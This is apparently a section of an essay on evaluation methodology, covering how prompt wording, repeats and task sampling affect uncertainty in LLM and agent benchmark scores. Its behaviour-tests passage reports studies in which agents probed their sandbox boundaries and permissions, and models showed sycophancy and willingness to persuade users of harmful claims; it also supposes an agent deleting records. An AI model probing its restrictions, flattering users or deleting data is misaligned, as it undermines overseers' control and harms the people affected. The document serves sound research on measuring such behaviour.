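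If the score is meant to represent other tasks too, adding new tasks may help more than adding phrasings or repeats. *Hidden Measurement Error* simulated this choice on a pool of 200 MMLU questions. The best plan was to add questions until the pool ran out and then add prompts. Running each question three times with one prompt produced 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error for the same number of calls. At larger budgets, averaging over prompts gave about half the error of using one prompt for every question.

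Repeating runs on the same problems can reduce the uncertainty in a score only so far. Zhou and colleagues found that differences between programming problems accounted for 59% to 95% of the variance in single results, depending on the model. Even unlimited repeats would leave that variance in place, so they could reduce the standard error for a claim about new problems by at most 23% for the model at 59% (√0.59 ≈ 0.77) and by about 3% for the model at 95%.

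The tutorial *How many prompts, models, and runs?* reaches a similar conclusion with simulated ratings of learners' writing. Using four wordings raised the reliability coefficient from 0.74 to 0.84, while running a single wording five times raised it only to 0.78. The tutorial recommends six to ten checked paraphrases for estimating how much the effects of different wordings vary, but a tester who only wants the average may need fewer if those effects are similar.

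Testing every question in every phrasing isn't always necessary. Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues, in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, estimated the spread of MMLU scores over 100 templates at the cost of two ordinary evaluations, so each template received about 2% of the questions. Their method, PromptEval, balances the sample so that every template and every question appears about equally often. In its simplest form, it then fits

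P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp[−(θ − β)]),

where θ measures how well a template works and β how hard a question is. The fitted model fills in the results that nobody collected. The researchers suggest reading the median as typical performance, the 95th percentile as what an expert prompt writer could achieve, and the 5th percentile as what an inexperienced user might get.

PromptEval would suit an agent benchmark that uses the same templates across tasks. The simple version gives each template one value of θ for all questions, so it captures effects shared across tasks but misses a phrasing that misleads the agent on only one. When every task has its own paraphrases, there is no common template whose effect can be estimated. The 5th percentile is an average score across tasks with a poor template, so a single request could score much lower.

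Another way to save money is to make extra calls only where results are unstable. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), which studies the effect of rewording graders' instructions, trained a small model to recognise stable cases and cut the average number of calls from 5 to 1.99. A similar filter for agent tasks would first need evidence that it can recognise stable cases among them.

### Tests of behaviour

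Tests of what an agent chooses to do, such as whether it tries to get around restrictions, often give every run the same short instruction. The effect of its wording is then present in every run, so even thousands of runs won't average it out.

In *Read and Ignore*, Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) gave ten models a folder of files and open-ended instructions such as "Do what you want." They counted boundary probing, which ranged from reasoning about blocked software imports to testing permissions. Most of it was harmless troubleshooting. Models probed 0.34 times per run in folders with realistic public-service records and 0.87 times per run in a nearly empty folder.

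The researchers then reworded the instructions for two small models, using sentences such as "It is entirely up to you what you do." In the nearly empty folder, one model's probing fell from 2.7–3.7 turns per run to 0.0–0.1. A safety report would therefore describe this model as regularly testing its limits or almost never doing so, depending on which wording was used. In a folder of city budget records, however, rewording raised Llama-3.1-8B's probing from 0.13 turns per run to 0.6–1.0.

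The first pilot had only 80 runs, about ten per model and wording, so the exact rates are uncertain. The share of Llama's runs that produced a file or a self-chosen task was 53% with the original wording of one instruction and between 80% and 100% with the rewordings. But when the researchers repeated the original wording, the share was 100%, so the increase is poor evidence that wording had an effect. Such comparisons need a repeat of the original wording as a control. The published repeat doesn't include probing rates, so it doesn't show whether the much larger change in probing could also occur without rewording.

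The models' general behaviour varied less. Across four folders and four rewordings, the files Llama wrote were always generic filler, and Qwen2.5-7B never wrote any files. Kozachek and Srivastava therefore consider the type of outcome more dependable than any model's exact rate, and they claim the 60% reduction in probing only for the instructions they used.

Alignment tests have given noisier results. In mid-2026, participants in a training programme spent five days testing 14 models with 26 variations of a few prompts. They measured honesty, willingness to persuade people of harmful claims, and sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Most effects varied by model and by test, but rewording a prompt changed nearly every model's sycophancy score more than repeating the same prompt did.

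Presenting a request as hypothetical had the clearest effect, making models more sycophantic, especially the weaker ones. That framing arguably changes the request, so the effect isn't clean evidence about paraphrasing. The project also used only seven base prompts and four runs per variation, and with so many comparisons some differences would stand out by chance. The results support testing several wordings, but they don't reliably show how much wording matters.

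The average over phrasings may be the wrong summary for harmful behaviour. If an agent deletes records under one ordinary wording in ten, a company with many customers will see deletions. The tester should also report the worst phrasing, after confirming with new runs that its result wasn't due to chance.

### The case for one fixed phrasing

A fixed phrasing makes results easy to compare across agents and years, because every agent receives the same text. It also requires fewer runs, since testing 500 tasks in five phrasings each would take at least 2,500. And people can check a single text thoroughly, as developers did for SWE-bench Verified.

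*Best Practice* (2026), guidance for outside testers from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of governments, lists comparability and cost control among its design principles. But it requires strict consistency only in grading. Whether every model should receive the same prompt depends on the goal. To measure the most a model can do, testers may adapt the prompt to each model, provided they do so on different tasks from those used for the final score. The guidance also says tests should resemble real use as far as practical. It excludes agent tests from its scope, though it notes that many of its practices apply to them.

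Scores are comparable only if every agent gets the same phrasings, but each task can have more than one. A benchmark could publish five checked versions of each task, including the original so that old scores remain comparable. Assigning one version to each task at random would avoid extra runs. Checking the versions costs money, but it only has to be done once per benchmark, and a tester with a small budget could check 100 rewritten tasks instead of all 500.

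A single public phrasing also encourages developers to optimise for it, much as training fitted the ALFWorld agents to one phrasing. Publishing five phrasings makes this harder but doesn't prevent it, so a benchmark should keep some phrasings private. One fixed phrasing is still reasonable for checking whether a software update has broken an agent, as long as nobody has trained or adjusted the agent on that text.

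### What leaderboards report

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* reviewed ten benchmarks in 2026 and found none that separated out the variance due to prompts. SWE-bench and τ-bench reported scores without intervals. Terminal-Bench 2.0 gave intervals, but they reflected only repeated runs of the same 89 tasks. In its system cards, OpenAI used a similar method and warned that it "can lead to overly tight confidence intervals".

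The paper's recalculated Terminal-Bench intervals include uncertainty from the choice of tasks and scaffold. The published intervals separated 4 of 16 pairs of neighbouring models, while the wider ones separated none, so the ranking is uncertain. Because the reanalysis didn't vary the task instructions, it doesn't show how much of that uncertainty comes from wording.

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard is an exception because it publishes a prompt robustness ratio for each agent, but that single figure leaves out much of what a reader needs to judge a drop in success. A fuller report would give the success rate on each phrasing, the number of runs, an interval that accounts for the choice of tasks, and the full text of each phrasing.

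Official guidance may move in that direction. NIST invited comments until March 31, 2026 on *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, draft guidance that covers both language models and agents. According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the draft acknowledges that an analysis "may not statistically account for factors such as prompt format". The Princeton researchers asked NIST to recommend repeated runs and rephrased prompts, and to have testers report how much performance changes. They also warned that benchmark errors can distort measures of reliability more than they distort accuracy, so testers who add phrasings should also check the original tasks and answer keys.
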